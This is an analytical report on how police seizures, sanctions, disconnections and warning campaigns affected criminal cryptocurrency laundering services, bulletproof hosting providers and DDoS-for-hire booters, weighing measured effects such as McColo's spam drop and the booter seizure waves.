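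On June 10, 2026, police arrested two alleged administrators in Georgia, seized more than 30 servers and took down 25 domains. They froze or seized about €778,000 in cryptocurrency. They also published 19 email domains that the group had used to register exchange accounts, so that exchanges could find and close those accounts. Losing the accounts may disrupt the group for longer than losing the website, because every new account needs another identity that can pass a check.

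Official announcements said AudiA6 was suspected of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025, but investigators have directly linked only a small part of its deposits to crime. The IRS's *Two charged in connection with cryptocurrency money laundering service* (2026) reports that US prosecutors counted 10,333 bitcoins deposited since 2021, worth about $390 million at the time. Only 393 of these, worth $19 million, came directly from known criminal sources. Others came indirectly from such sources, but the prosecutors didn't say how many. TRM Labs traced $63 million to ransomware alone, whereas Chainalysis, as NewsBTC reported, put ransomware and stolen funds together at more than $16 million. That gap is large given that both companies analyze the same public ledger, though different definitions may explain part of it.

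TRM Labs estimates that AudiA6's incoming volume peaked in 2023 and fell in each of the next two years. Because the decline began well before the arrests, comparing volume in the months before and after them would exaggerate their effect. TRM Labs published its figures when the arrests were announced, which was too early to show where customers went.

They had at least one established alternative. SEVA had laundered money for Russian-speaking criminals since at least 2015, and its customers included the ransomware groups Conti and Rhysida (Markovic, 2026, *Police dismantle crypto laundering service used by Conti and Rhysida*). It could deliver cash in Russia, the EU and the United States. A German-led operation shut it down in early December 2026. Closing two such services within six months comes closer than any single seizure to the persistent pressure that worked against software sellers,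 but it is too soon to see a result.

### What sanctions did to mixers

Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, is a set of programs that runs without a company holding the coins. Chainalysis found that its inflows fell by 68% in the 30 days after the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022. Its website went offline, but anyone with the technical knowledge could still use the programs.

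The 68% drop probably overstates the effect of the sanctions. A single theft, from Harmony Bridge in June 2022, supplied 65.7% of the stolen funds that entered Tornado Cash in the 60 days before the sanctions, and inflows would likely have dropped once the thieves had finished, even without sanctions. The contrast with Garantex is still striking. Many of Tornado Cash's users had lawful reasons to want privacy and something to lose by breaking US law, while most of Garantex's users were beyond the reach of US law. Hydra's inflows fell to zero after sanctions in the same year, but only because police seized its servers at the same time.

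Chainalysis also estimated what criminals would have earned if the US had not sanctioned the laundering services they used. Blockworks reports that people who ran cybercrime services earned an average of $750,000 less than this estimate, while shops selling stolen financial data earned almost $5,000 more. These results depend on Chainalysis's forecast of revenue without sanctions, and a few very large losses could account for much of the $750,000 average.

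Over a longer period, ransomware groups did move away from mixers. TRM Labs estimates that they sent mixers $152 million in 2021 and $48 million in 2024, after police closed the largest one, ChipMixer. The money they sent through cross-chain bridges, which move value from one blockchain to another, more than doubled to $100 million in 2025. This increase made up for roughly half of the drop in money sent to mixers. Bridges have many lawful users, so they are harder to close than a mixer that advertises to criminals.

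### Customers or operators?

Cryptocurrency creates work for both sides of a sale. Customers have to open an exchange account, buy coins and send them to the right address. Operators have to turn the coins into ordinary money without revealing who they are.

Sellers seem to lose more money from losing customers who don't switch to cryptocurrency than from cash-out fees, at least for cheap services. The booter vDOS lost nearly half its revenue as it came to depend on Bitcoin. If it had kept the customers it lost and paid AudiA6's top commission for cashing out, it would have lost only 10%. High-risk merchants pay about that much to process cards, so cash-out fees alone are hardly a deterrent.

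Besides paying fees, criminals risk arrest or losing their coins, and this risk may weigh more heavily on large operators. Chainalysis found that ransomware groups left unusually large sums in personal wallets in 2024, which it attributes mostly to fear of the police. But Bitcoin's price more than doubled that year, so the hope of further gains would also explain it.

The vDOS figures are also about ten years old, and customers have had time since then to get used to cryptocurrency. Ransomware never depended on willing buyers in the same way, because the people who have to obtain the coins are victims under pressure. The main payment problem left for a ransomware group is converting the coins into ordinary money.

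Some sellers use a shared cryptocurrency processor for convenience, and it plays much the same role as an acquiring bank. Hundreds of shops selling stolen financial data took payment through one called UAPS until US and Dutch authorities took it down. The shops' revenue fell by slightly more than half in 2024, to $220.1 million, which Chainalysis attributes partly to the takedown. Later revisions may shrink the fall, but it suggests that criminals can create a chokepoint even when the technology doesn't require one.

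### Is money on a public ledger easier to seize?

Some argue that cryptocurrency makes criminal payments easier to trace because the ledger is permanent, so investigators can follow a payment years later without asking a bank for records. TRM Labs says it traced about $7 million from the 2022 breach of LastPass, a password manager, through a mixer and into AudiA6 in 2025.

The opposing argument is that police may find cryptocurrency but still be unable to seize it. An address doesn't include its owner's name, and police can't move coins from a private wallet without its key. AudiA6 could return a customer's coins within an hour, before most courts could act. With card payments, by contrast, the merchant's bank already holds some of the seller's money.

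The table compares Cryptomixer and ChipMixer by how long each took, on average, to turn over as much money as was seized. The Cryptomixer figures come from ThaiCERT's *Law Enforcement Shuts Down Cryptomixer in Major Crypto Crime Takedown* (2025), and the ChipMixer figures come from Breached.company's *EUR 25 million seized as authorities shut down cryptocurrency mixing service*.

| Business | Total processed | Frozen or seized | Equivalent turnover |
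|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptomixer, 2016–2025 | €1.3 billion | €25 million | About two months |
| ChipMixer, 2017–2023 | €2.73 billion | €44.2 million | About one month |
| Card merchant with 10% held for 180 days | Any amount | 10% of six months' sales | 18 days |
| AudiA6, 2022–2025 | €336 million | €0.78 million | About three days |
| Garantex, 2019–2025 | $96 billion | $26 million | About 14 hours |

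The two mixers lost more by this measure than a card merchant would, and the other two services lost much less. The amount depends on how much a service is holding when police arrive, and most of that may belong to its customers. The bank's holdback is more predictable and comes out of the seller's own revenue.

SEVA could be a large exception. Markovic reports that authorities froze more than €270 million, but Meduza's *Serbia arrests two Russians suspected of running a crypto platform* (2026) reports that SEVA laundered €272 million in total. Markovic's version is more plausible because SEVA's Bitcoin addresses alone handled over $620 million.

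Stablecoins come closest to restoring a bank's power to block payments, because the issuer can freeze a balance wherever it is held. This only helps if the issuer cooperates. Tether often does, but A7A5's issuer is a Kyrgyz company with ties to a sanctioned Russian bank, which is presumably part of why the coin appeals to Garantex's former customers.

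## What happened when hosting companies that served criminals were cut off?

Criminals need servers for their websites and for the software that controls infected computers. Ordinary hosting companies often shut these servers down after complaints, so many criminals turn to bulletproof hosting, whose providers promise to ignore abuse complaints and police requests. In 2008, the loss of one hosting company cut the world's spam by at least half. Even so, hosting looked like a poor chokepoint in 2010 because spammers could replace it cheaply.

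### Why resellers are harder to isolate

Early bulletproof hosts ran their own networks. They owned the servers, held the internet addresses and bought connections from larger carriers. This made them less dependent on suppliers that might drop them, but also easy to identify. Complaints about a host's customers all led to its network, so security companies could block the whole network and the carriers could disconnect every customer at once.

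Many hosts that serve criminals now rent servers from lawful companies and resell them. A large lawful company has thousands of honest customers, so a few criminal servers barely change its overall record, and blocking its whole network would harm many of those customers.

Some hosts split the business further. *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) describes one that operated through an American shell company with anonymous directors. It kept its servers in another company's Dutch data center, bought its internet connection through a reseller and leased its IP addresses from several brokers. Each company could refer an investigator to the next. Arnold, who works for Spamhaus, a publisher of lists of abusive networks, says he knows of cases where a supplier passed police requests on to the people running the bulletproof host, which can warn them that they are under investigation.

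Address brokers make this arrangement particularly resilient, because if a broker takes its addresses back, the host can lease others and assign them to its servers. Not every host treats addresses as disposable, though. In August 2025, Spamhaus saw a US host buy addresses it had been renting.

Hosts with their own networks survive mainly where police are less of a threat, notably in Russia. Elsewhere they risk losing their fixed property. One Dutch host stayed in business after a raid in 2020, but the raid seems to have changed what it would sell. It largely cleared its network of malware and phishing and, in Spamhaus's assessment, now limits its customers to pirated content and similar material.

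### McColo

McColo was a Californian hosting company with its own network. Its servers controlled several of the largest spam botnets, which are groups of infected computers that send email on command. On November 11, 2008, its two main carriers disconnected it after the journalist Brian Krebs showed them evidence of what it hosted.

At the time, estimates of the fall in global spam ranged from half to three-quarters. Google, which filtered email for businesses, measured a fall of about 70% and found that spam had returned to its earlier level by late March 2009, a little over four months after the cutoff.

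Few interventions have produced evidence as clear as McColo's disconnection did. Spam fell almost immediately, by far more than it ordinarily fluctuates, and several companies' filters recorded the drop. If spam recovered at a steady rate, the disconnection prevented six to seven weeks' worth of normal volume, with very little harm to anyone but McColo and its customers. However, spam counts don't measure how much the spammers lost in sales.

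Spam recovered because the computers sending it were still infected and had lost only the servers that controlled them. When computers in the Srizbi botnet couldn't reach their usual server, they generated new domain names by a formula and tried those. The security company FireEye worked out the formula and registered the names first, but stopped when this became too expensive. About two weeks after the disconnection, Srizbi's operators registered the next names and regained control from servers in Estonia. Those servers soon went offline too, but other botnets kept growing. McColo came back online for part of a weekend through another carrier, and the operators of the Rustock botnet used the time to redirect their infected computers to servers in Russia.

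### What the MaxiDed database shows

Dutch and Thai police closed the bulletproof host MaxiDed in May 2018 and arrested its alleged owner and administrator. The Dutch police rebuilt the company's database from the seized servers and gave researchers access to it. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) used it in *Platforms in Everything* to study more than seven years of orders, payments and suppliers.

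The researchers had good reason to trust the data because it agreed with what police had collected from a wiretap that ran for more than two years. However, they could match only 17 of the 31 transactions recorded over ten days for one account at the payment company WebMoney with WebMoney's own records.

MaxiDed owned no network and increasingly left the buying of servers to others. A typical sale worked like this:

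1. An outside merchant finds a server on offer at a lawful hosting company and lists it on MaxiDed at a higher price. The merchant ticks boxes for the kinds of abuse it will allow.
2. A customer chooses the server and pays MaxiDed in advance, without knowing that the merchant exists.
3. MaxiDed keeps 20% and passes the rest to the merchant.
4. The merchant rents the server from the lawful company and hands it over to the customer.

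Servers that allowed abuse were surprisingly cheap. The median price of a virtual server that allowed it was $35 a month, compared with $25 for one that didn't. For physical servers, the prices were $146 and $95.

The low prices partly reflect that customers carried the risk. They got no refund if the lawful company closed a server early, so they rented for shorter periods when they planned something riskier. In the riskiest category, which allowed attacks with forged sender addresses, the typical rental lasted 31 days. Lawful companies closed 19% of these servers early, and the customer typically lost six days. At the category's median price of $174 a month, each closure cost the customer about $34 in lost rent, or less than $7 when averaged across all rentals in the category. This leaves out the trouble of moving, but it suggests that complaints to lawful hosts were a minor expense for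 MaxiDed's customers.

Blocklists did little better. In 2016, the list that caught the most flagged 85 of the 985 addresses in the researchers' data.

Noroozian and colleagues looked for inputs that someone could have cut off. The table sets out what they found.

| Possible target | How concentrated it was | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | Two made 70% of sales of servers that allowed abuse | Outsiders couldn't see them, and they could move to another platform |
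| Lawful hosting companies | 15 of 394 supplied half of the sold servers that allowed abuse | Hundreds of others could replace them |
| Payments | WebMoney brought in 44% of revenue and Bitcoin 39% | MaxiDed was moving toward cryptocurrency |
| Profit margin | About $280,000 of profit on $3.4 million of revenue | The owners had another, more profitable business |
| The platform itself | One company | Police operations like this are rare and hard to repeat |

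The merchants were hard to find because they mostly bought servers as ordinary retail customers. Earlier detection methods relied on public records of hosting companies assigning blocks of addresses to resellers. The researchers checked a sample of servers at 22 reputable hosting companies and found such records for only 24% of the servers, and none of those records named MaxiDed.

Cutting off some of the supply would also have achieved little because MaxiDed offered far more servers than it could sell. Customers had ordered only about one in five of the packages that allowed abuse.

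The researchers therefore see MaxiDed's thin margins as one of the few promising targets. A 9% rise in what it paid merchants and hosting companies would have wiped out its recorded profit, which didn't account for the costs of wages, offices and equipment. It was losing money by 2017.

But MaxiDed's owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that distributed child sexual abuse material, among other things. DepFile rented its servers through MaxiDed and left almost $400,000 of bills unpaid. DepFile made about $4.4 million in profit between 2013 and 2018, so the owners could have afforded to run MaxiDed at a loss. A small rise in costs therefore looks less threatening than the margin suggests, at least for this host.

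The database ends with the takedown, so it can't show where the customers and merchants went. The researchers expected the takedown to do little harm to the merchants, apart from the loss of any payments MaxiDed still owed them.

### Sanctions on Zservers, Aeza and Stark Industries

Since 2025, governments have added sanctions to these seizures. In principle, sanctions work well against layered hosts that rent servers and addresses from Western companies, because those companies must comply. But they can cut off a sanctioned host only if they recognize it as their customer.

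In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the hosting company Zservers, which they accused of supporting the ransomware group LockBit. Dutch police seized 127 of the company's servers that week (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). The count does not show whether Zservers' customers or its remaining addresses reappeared elsewhere.

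The US sanctioned the Russian hosting company Aeza Group and four of its leaders on July 1, 2025, in coordination with Britain's National Crime Agency. TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Aeza Group* (2025) lists the operators of two password-stealing programs, Meduza and Lumma, among Aeza's customers. Aeza's supply chain survived the sanctions, according to Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected*.

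Stark Industries is a clearer case of infrastructure changing hands. It was a British company with servers in a Dutch data center, and it relied on other companies' infrastructure, as Centripetal's *Insights into the Persistence and Resilience of Bulletproof Hosting* explains. The EU sanctioned it for allegedly enabling Russian cyber operations. Dutch investigators say another company then took over its infrastructure. They had to follow the equipment to its new owner, and in May 2026 they arrested two men and seized 800 servers.

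### What happened to Media Land's customers

The best-measured case is Media Land, a Russian hosting company that the US, Britain and Australia sanctioned on November 19, 2025. Its operator, who used the name yalishanda, sold fast flux, a service that points a customer's domain name to a constantly changing group of rented front-end servers, so blocking one address achieves little.

Western sanctions evidently didn't stop yalishanda's hosting service, which was still fully operational in early April 2026, according to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026). It failed later that month, after a Moscow court had put yalishanda under house arrest in a payment fraud case. A major criminal forum banned him after a customer complained about the outage. The Russian case therefore seems to have disrupted the service more than the sanctions had.

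Intel 471, a security company, started with 2,240 customer domains that were active before the outage. They used 179 addresses at 19 hosting companies. By June 2026:

- 801 of the domains (36%) were no longer active.
- 1,156 (52%) were still active on servers that Intel 471 associated with yalishanda.
- 283 (13%) were active somewhere else.

Intel 471 concludes that the disruption was only partly effective, and even that may overstate its effect. Many of these domains were probably used for phishing, and phishing sites tend to be short-lived, so some of the 801 would have disappeared within two months anyway. Comparing them with domains at an undisrupted host would show how many. The count could also understate the effect, because it covers only old domains and would miss any drop in new business.

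It is also uncertain how many customers left. The most common new destination was Cloudflare, with 84 domains. Intel 471 takes this as a sign that some customers would rather risk detection at a mainstream company than stay with an underground one. But Cloudflare often sits in front of a server that someone else runs. Arnold reports that criminals regularly put such services in front of bulletproof hosts, so some of the 84 domains may never have changed hosts.

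New sellers appeared quickly. One of them, reming, had allegedly been a reseller for yalishanda. After the outage, he launched his own fast-flux service at $80 per domain and advertised better uptime for the same price. Intel 471 expects such newcomers to have weaker security at first, which would give investigators an opportunity.

### The seizure of Virtualine's domain

On October 27, 2026, US authorities announced that they had seized virtualine.net, the website of a Russian-speaking host that also used at least five other names. Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the money from illicit sources that TRM Labs traced to bulletproof hosts that year, according to *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026). Nearly 44% of the direct payments to Virtualine came from a Russian drug market, and nearly 17% came from a sextortion scheme. These figures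 cover only cryptocurrency from addresses that TRM Labs could identify.

In March 2026, Virtualine began advertising a protection plan for customers who had drawn the attention of the authorities. If police sent a request about a customer's server, Virtualine would move the server to a shell company with no visible link to Virtualine and switch the server back on. According to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine was still hosting a website that sold illicit sexual images.

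Police may have seized much more than the domain. A day after the US announcement, Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* that Dutch police had seized dozens of servers in Limburg from a bulletproof host they didn't name and obtained information on more than 3,000 customers. The host was probably Virtualine, since *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (Markovic, 2026) says a Dutch regional force took part in the American-led investigation. The Russian technology site CNews also says, in *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026), that Virtualine lost most of its servers.

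If so, the customer records may do more lasting damage than losing the servers, because customers can rent another server but can't remove their details from a police database. TRM Labs cautions that seizing a domain doesn't show that its operator has stopped working. The Justice Department announced no charges with the seizure and didn't identify the operators.

### Rented virtual machines

A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. Many criminals rent one, log in remotely, send fraudulent emails and then abandon it. They don't need it to stay online for months despite complaints, as the owner of a criminal website might.

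In January 2026, Microsoft acted against RedVDS, which rented virtual machines for $24 a month. Its users included the people behind Tycoon 2FA, a phishing kit. Datta reports in *Microsoft leads global coalition in coordinated attack against Tycoon 2FA* that RedVDS later lost more than 95% of its infrastructure. The article doesn't explain how the loss was measured or what counts as infrastructure, and Microsoft supports its publisher.

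Even if the figure is right, it measures only one seller's losses. If RedVDS had 1,000 machines and lost 950, and its customers then rented 900 from competitors, RedVDS would have lost 95% of its capacity but its customers only 5% of theirs.

In September 2026, Microsoft and Google took down a marketplace that sold virtual machines with free software. *Microsoft, Google took down $66 million cybercrime marketplace that sold virtual machines* (Cawley, 2026) describes it as a $66 million marketplace, but that figure doesn't show how much crime the takedown prevented. Microsoft and Google are unusually well placed to find out because they filter email for very large numbers of people. They could count the fraudulent messages sent from rented machines, including those rented from other sellers, before and after the takedown.

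## What did repeated seizures do to DDoS-for-hire services?

Booters, also called DDoS-for-hire services (DDoS stands for distributed denial of service), are probably the best-measured criminal service market. Researchers have recorded their attacks continuously since 2014, and police have seized booters in batches on known dates, some more than once. By contrast, few of the hosting takedowns came with a count of the crime that followed.

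### How researchers count the attacks

The evidence comes from decoy servers (honeypots), NETSCOUT's alerts, the running totals that most booters display, and visits to seized websites. Researchers have copied the booters' totals every week since November 2017. After a seizure, police can redirect a booter's domain to a warning page that logs every visit. The page used from December 2022 logged 20.7 million requests in under eight months.

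*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared its honeypot data with a partial attack log leaked from Webstresser, once the largest booter. The honeypots had recorded 97% of the attacks that used three common protocols, but only a third of all the attacks that were probably bounced off other machines. The honeypot data is therefore better for tracking changes over time than for estimating the total number of attacks.

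The booters' own totals are more reliable than one might expect, though one booter started its counter at 150,000 and another reported suspiciously round numbers. Collier and colleagues tested the ten busiest booters' figures and found that they varied as real counts do. The figures also correlated moderately with the honeypot data (0.47).

### Fifteen domains in December 2018

On December 19, 2018, the FBI announced that it had seized 15 booter domains and arrested three operators. Some of the domains were duplicates or already inactive, so the seizure took seven working services offline.

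Collier and colleagues used an interrupted time series and estimated that attacks stayed 32% below the expected level for ten weeks (95% confidence interval 27–37%). Attacks on US targets were 49% below the expected level, while attacks on French targets barely changed, perhaps because French-speaking customers used different booters.

The seizure also left the market more concentrated. Three large booters had dominated it, and after two of them closed, the third ended up with about 60% of the attacks that booters reported. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

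*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that the same seizure brought no significant relief for victims. It compared traffic at a major internet exchange, where networks connect to each other, and at two internet providers during the 30 and 40 days before and after the seizure. Traffic toward the misconfigured machines fell sharply. In the 30-day comparison, requests at one provider to time servers, which booters often exploit, dropped to about 40% of their earlier level. But neither the traffic from such machines to victims nor the number of victims fell significantly. Some of the requests that stopped may have been scans for usable machines rather than attacks.

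The researchers also found that seizing a domain can do little to disrupt a booter. Before the seizure, they had bought attacks from four booters to use against their own network. The FBI seized the domain of one of these, but three days later the service was back among the world's million most popular websites under a new domain. Its operator had registered the new domain in June and kept it in reserve, and customers could log in with their old passwords.

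The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they counted different attacks. Kopp and colleagues counted victims of time-server attacks that exceeded one gigabit per second and came from more than ten machines. The drop in the honeypot data was mostly in attacks that exploited another protocol, LDAP. The size threshold may also have excluded many ordinary booter attacks. The cheap attacks the researchers bought averaged 1.4 gigabits per second, but only about a fifth of such traffic reached them through the exchange's shared connections, so a similar attack would have fallen well below the threshold at the exchange.

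The measured effect also depends on the baseline. Collier and colleagues suggest that the other study found a smaller effect because it covered only a few months and so did not account for seasonal variation. They also estimate that attacks had already been 40% below the expected level for the eight weeks before the seizure, which they link to the sentencing of the men behind the Mirai botnet. Comparing the weeks after the seizure with those eight weeks would have shown little or no decline.

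This also makes the 32% figure less certain, since part of the earlier shortfall might have continued without any seizure. The researchers also looked for periods of unusually few attacks first and then matched them to events in the news. They found five such periods in under three years and had about a dozen events to choose from, so a match or two could be a coincidence. The 2018 seizure is one of the more convincing matches because the booters' own counters dropped at the same time and several services visibly disappeared.

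### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

Four years later, in December 2022, police carried out a larger operation, seizing 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 they seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December. Vu and colleagues studied both waves. Some of them had helped the police choose the targets, which could have biased them toward finding a success, but their conclusions about the seizures were unfavorable.

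After the first wave of seizures, 23 of the 48 booters never came back. The other 25 returned after a median of 19 hours, mostly under nearly the same name with a different ending, such as .net instead of .com. The seized sites had drawn 20,000–25,000 visits a day, but the replacements settled at around 5,000.

All 11 booters returned after the second wave, in a median of 42 hours. This was slower than after the first wave, but the operators had become quicker at the technical work. Among the nine booters seized twice, the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site was one hour.

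The table shows how attacks changed. The percentages come from the coefficients in Vu and colleagues' models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Data | Attacks a week, before and after the first wave | Estimated effect of the first wave | Estimated effect of the second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | +27% (−27% to +121%) |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | −33% (−58% to +9%) |
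| NETSCOUT alerts, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | +3% (−10% to +17%) |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | 0% (−9% to +9%) |

UDP carries the reflected attacks that booters typically sell. NETSCOUT's alerts for other attacks also declined, from about 300,000 to 240,000 a week, but the seizures had no significant effect on them in the model. This suggests that the drop in UDP attacks came from the seizures' effect on booters, not just from a quiet period for all attackers.

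Vu and colleagues summarize the first wave's effect as a 20–40% reduction that lasted at most about six weeks. The honeypots' confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a sizable effect from the second wave, but the NETSCOUT alerts and the booters' counters are more precise, and both suggest that any effect was small.

Kristoff's *Global DDoS-for-hire Takedown* examines the NETSCOUT data in more detail. The worldwide totals were too broad to show a clear effect, so he looked at networks and methods that booter customers favor. Attacks on a large American broadband provider and a large European hosting company dropped suddenly around the date of the first wave. The average number of attacks through time servers was 40% lower than before the wave. But attacks had also declined over the same weeks a year earlier, though more gradually, so Kristoff calls the worldwide decrease only "probable".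 Choosing which networks to examine after seeing the totals also makes it easier to find an effect.

The market's two largest booters, which together reported over half of all attacks, survived both waves. They did not absorb the seized booters' customers, unlike the large booter that survived in 2018. Smaller newcomers supplied most of the recovery (*Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper).

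### Why the second wave did less

The first wave had already removed the operators who were easiest to discourage. One wrote on Telegram the day after the seizure that his illegal income was risky and unsustainable. Another later offered his source code for sale and looked for freelance programming work. Nearly everyone targeted in May had lost a domain in December and chosen to carry on. They had recent practice at recovering from a seizure, and some kept spare domains ready.

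The second wave also had less traffic to disrupt. If the seized sites had about 22,500 visits a day before December and their replacements had 5,000, the first wave removed about 17,500 daily visits. The second wave cut visits to the replacements by 70%, or about 3,500 a day, which was a fifth of the first wave's reduction, and visits recovered within two weeks. If attacks had fallen in proportion to visits, a 20–40% drop in the first wave would imply a 4–8% drop in the second, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the honeypot data. But visits are an imperfect measure of attacks, because the customers who stayed probably launched more attacks than those who left.

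A Christmas lull may also have exaggerated the first wave's effect.

Vu and colleagues suggest two explanations for this result. Seizures may drive out only weakly committed operators, or it may take more waves to drive out the rest. Two waves are too few to tell which is right.

### Wholesalers and registrars

Many small booters buy their attacks from larger ones through automated connections, so seizing one supplier can disable several booters at once. Four of the ten main suppliers were also among the ten largest booters by number of attacks.

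Most buyers seem to have noticed the seizures quickly. Within a week of the first wave, automated connections to the seized sites fell from about 1,400 a day to fewer than 300, probably because resellers had found another supplier or given up. But one customer, probably a reseller, was still ordering three-hour attacks from a defunct booter months later.

Webstresser is the best test of how much a wholesaler matters. Police seized its domain and arrested its alleged administrators in April 2018, and some smaller booters that had apparently relied on it disappeared at the same time. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks fell by only 21%, in a drop that began two weeks after the seizure and lasted three weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, which the researchers interpret as revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation. The wholesale trade was concentrated, but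 the remaining booters could evidently replace a lost supplier within weeks.

Domain registrars were another shared input. In the first wave, 43 of the 49 domains (88%) had US registrars, and 40 of those were registered with one American company, Namecheap. In the second wave, nine of 13 (69%) had US registrars, including seven at Namecheap. Vu and colleagues see a declining reliance on American companies, which would make future seizures harder because US warrants don't bind foreign registrars. But the evidence is thin, because four of the 13 domains had foreign registrars, compared with the one or two expected at the first wave's rate.

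### How much each action prevented

Multiplying each reduction's size by its duration gives a rough measure of the attacks prevented, in weeks of normal volume. The table's estimates come from Collier and colleagues for 2016–2018 and from Vu and colleagues for the last two rows.

| Action | Reduction | Duration | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum closed its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 weeks' worth |
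| Police closed Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seized 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seized 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 2.4 |
| Police seized 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | – |

None of these comes close to the disconnection of McColo, which prevented six to seven weeks' worth of spam. Police would need an operation as effective as the one in December 2022 about every six weeks to keep attacks 20–40% lower all year.

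The most effective action on this list was the closure of a forum section, rather than a seizure. Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, shut the section where booters advertised after its owner spoke with an FBI agent by phone. This made it harder for customers to find and compare booters. But the effect can't be attributed to the closure alone, because police had arrested vDOS's alleged operators seven weeks earlier and two alleged operators of Lizard Stresser in the same month as the closure.

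Light Blue Touchpaper argues that even a few weeks with fewer attacks are worthwhile during school holidays and at Christmas, when attacks usually increase.

### Warning the customers

Seizures leave demand largely intact, so police have also tried to discourage customers. Booter customers seem unusually easy to reach. Only about 2% of visits to seized domains came through known proxies, which hide a visitor's location, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Many customers also wrongly believe using a booter is legal.

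From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. The advertisements cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, using an index set to 100 for both countries in June 2016. While the advertisements ran, attacks on the UK stopped growing for about six months, and attacks on the US grew faster than before. The slope of the UK trend line fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1, while the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Growth in the UK resumed after a spike in August.

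The American comparison makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after count, but it still comes from only one country and one campaign. A British court also sentenced a man for his part in vDOS on December 19, 2017, just before the advertisements began, though a sentence alone is unlikely to have stopped growth for half a year. The method depends on people in Britain mostly attacking British targets, which is plausible for gamers but hard to confirm. Vu and colleagues report that later campaigns in other European countries had mixed short-term effects.

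The seizures pushed attacks below their earlier level for some weeks, while the advertisements only stopped attacks from rising, probably by putting off newcomers. The advertisements would therefore matter most in a fast-growing market. They were also much cheaper than the seizures, and police could keep running them without waiting for new warrants.

The NCA set up its fake booters before the December 2022 seizures to catch customers looking for a replacement. Visitors who tried to register got a warning instead of an attack service, and officers later visited a few of them. Vu and colleagues counted 7,001 visits to the sites over about two months. At their peak on December 30, the sites drew about a third as many visits as all the seized and replacement domains combined, but interest faded within about a week.

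Three months later, the NCA revealed the fake sites, which gave customers a reason to suspect any unfamiliar booter. Some Hack Forums members warned others to avoid all booters. The number of attacks the fake sites prevented is unknown because they ran at the same time as the seizures.

### Operation PowerOFF since 2024

The seizures are part of Operation PowerOFF, an international police campaign that has continued since the May 2023 wave. In December 2024, police closed 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action. In May 2025, authorities seized nine more domains, and Polish police arrested four administrators. Earlier seizures had not stopped several of the four, who had operated sites that US authorities had seized before, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*.

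The April 2026 round put much more effort into customers. Police from 21 countries took down 53 domains, made four arrests and sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected users, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). *Operation PowerOFF* (Paganini, 2026) reports that police also had databases with more than three million user accounts. Many of those accounts probably belonged to people who never bought an attack. If 15% belonged to paying customers, as at Asylum Stresser, the warnings would have reached at most one in six of those customers.

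American authorities seized eight of the domains, including that of Vac Stresser, which purportedly launched tens of thousands of attacks a day. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* also reports searches of the servers behind the websites and a new search-engine advertising campaign with the Dutch police. Searching servers could do more damage than seizing domains if it disables the wholesalers' equipment, but the announcement doesn't say how much equipment, if any, went offline.

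Some operators have a lot of money to lose. Greig reports that NightmareStresser, which US authorities seized again in September 2026, advertised attacks for €25 to €19,999. An operator with a few customers at the top of that range could easily afford another domain.

None of the announcements estimates an effect on attacks, and general industry figures are mixed. *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) described attacks in early September as possibly fewer but more intense, and gave law enforcement some credit. In late October, *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that attacks were increasing. The 38% increase is probably relative to the previous quarter, because Cloudflare counted only 8.3 million attacks of all kinds in the third quarter of 2025.

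The fastest growth was in the kinds of attack a booter might sell. Attacks under ten minutes and below one gigabit per second rose by 208%. Attacks that bounce off domain name servers, a common booter method, rose by 215%. This growth is hard to reconcile with a lasting effect from the April round. But it doesn't show that the round failed, because Cloudflare can't see who ordered an attack and protects a changing set of customers. An attacker who sends three short bursts instead of one long one may also be counted three times.

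### The botnets behind the largest attacks

The biggest attacks come from botnets of hijacked cameras, video recorders and home routers, which send traffic directly at the victim. On March 19, 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four of these botnets: Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices, and some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, then a record. The operators sold access to other criminals, so a botnet could be a wholesale supplier, much like a large booter.

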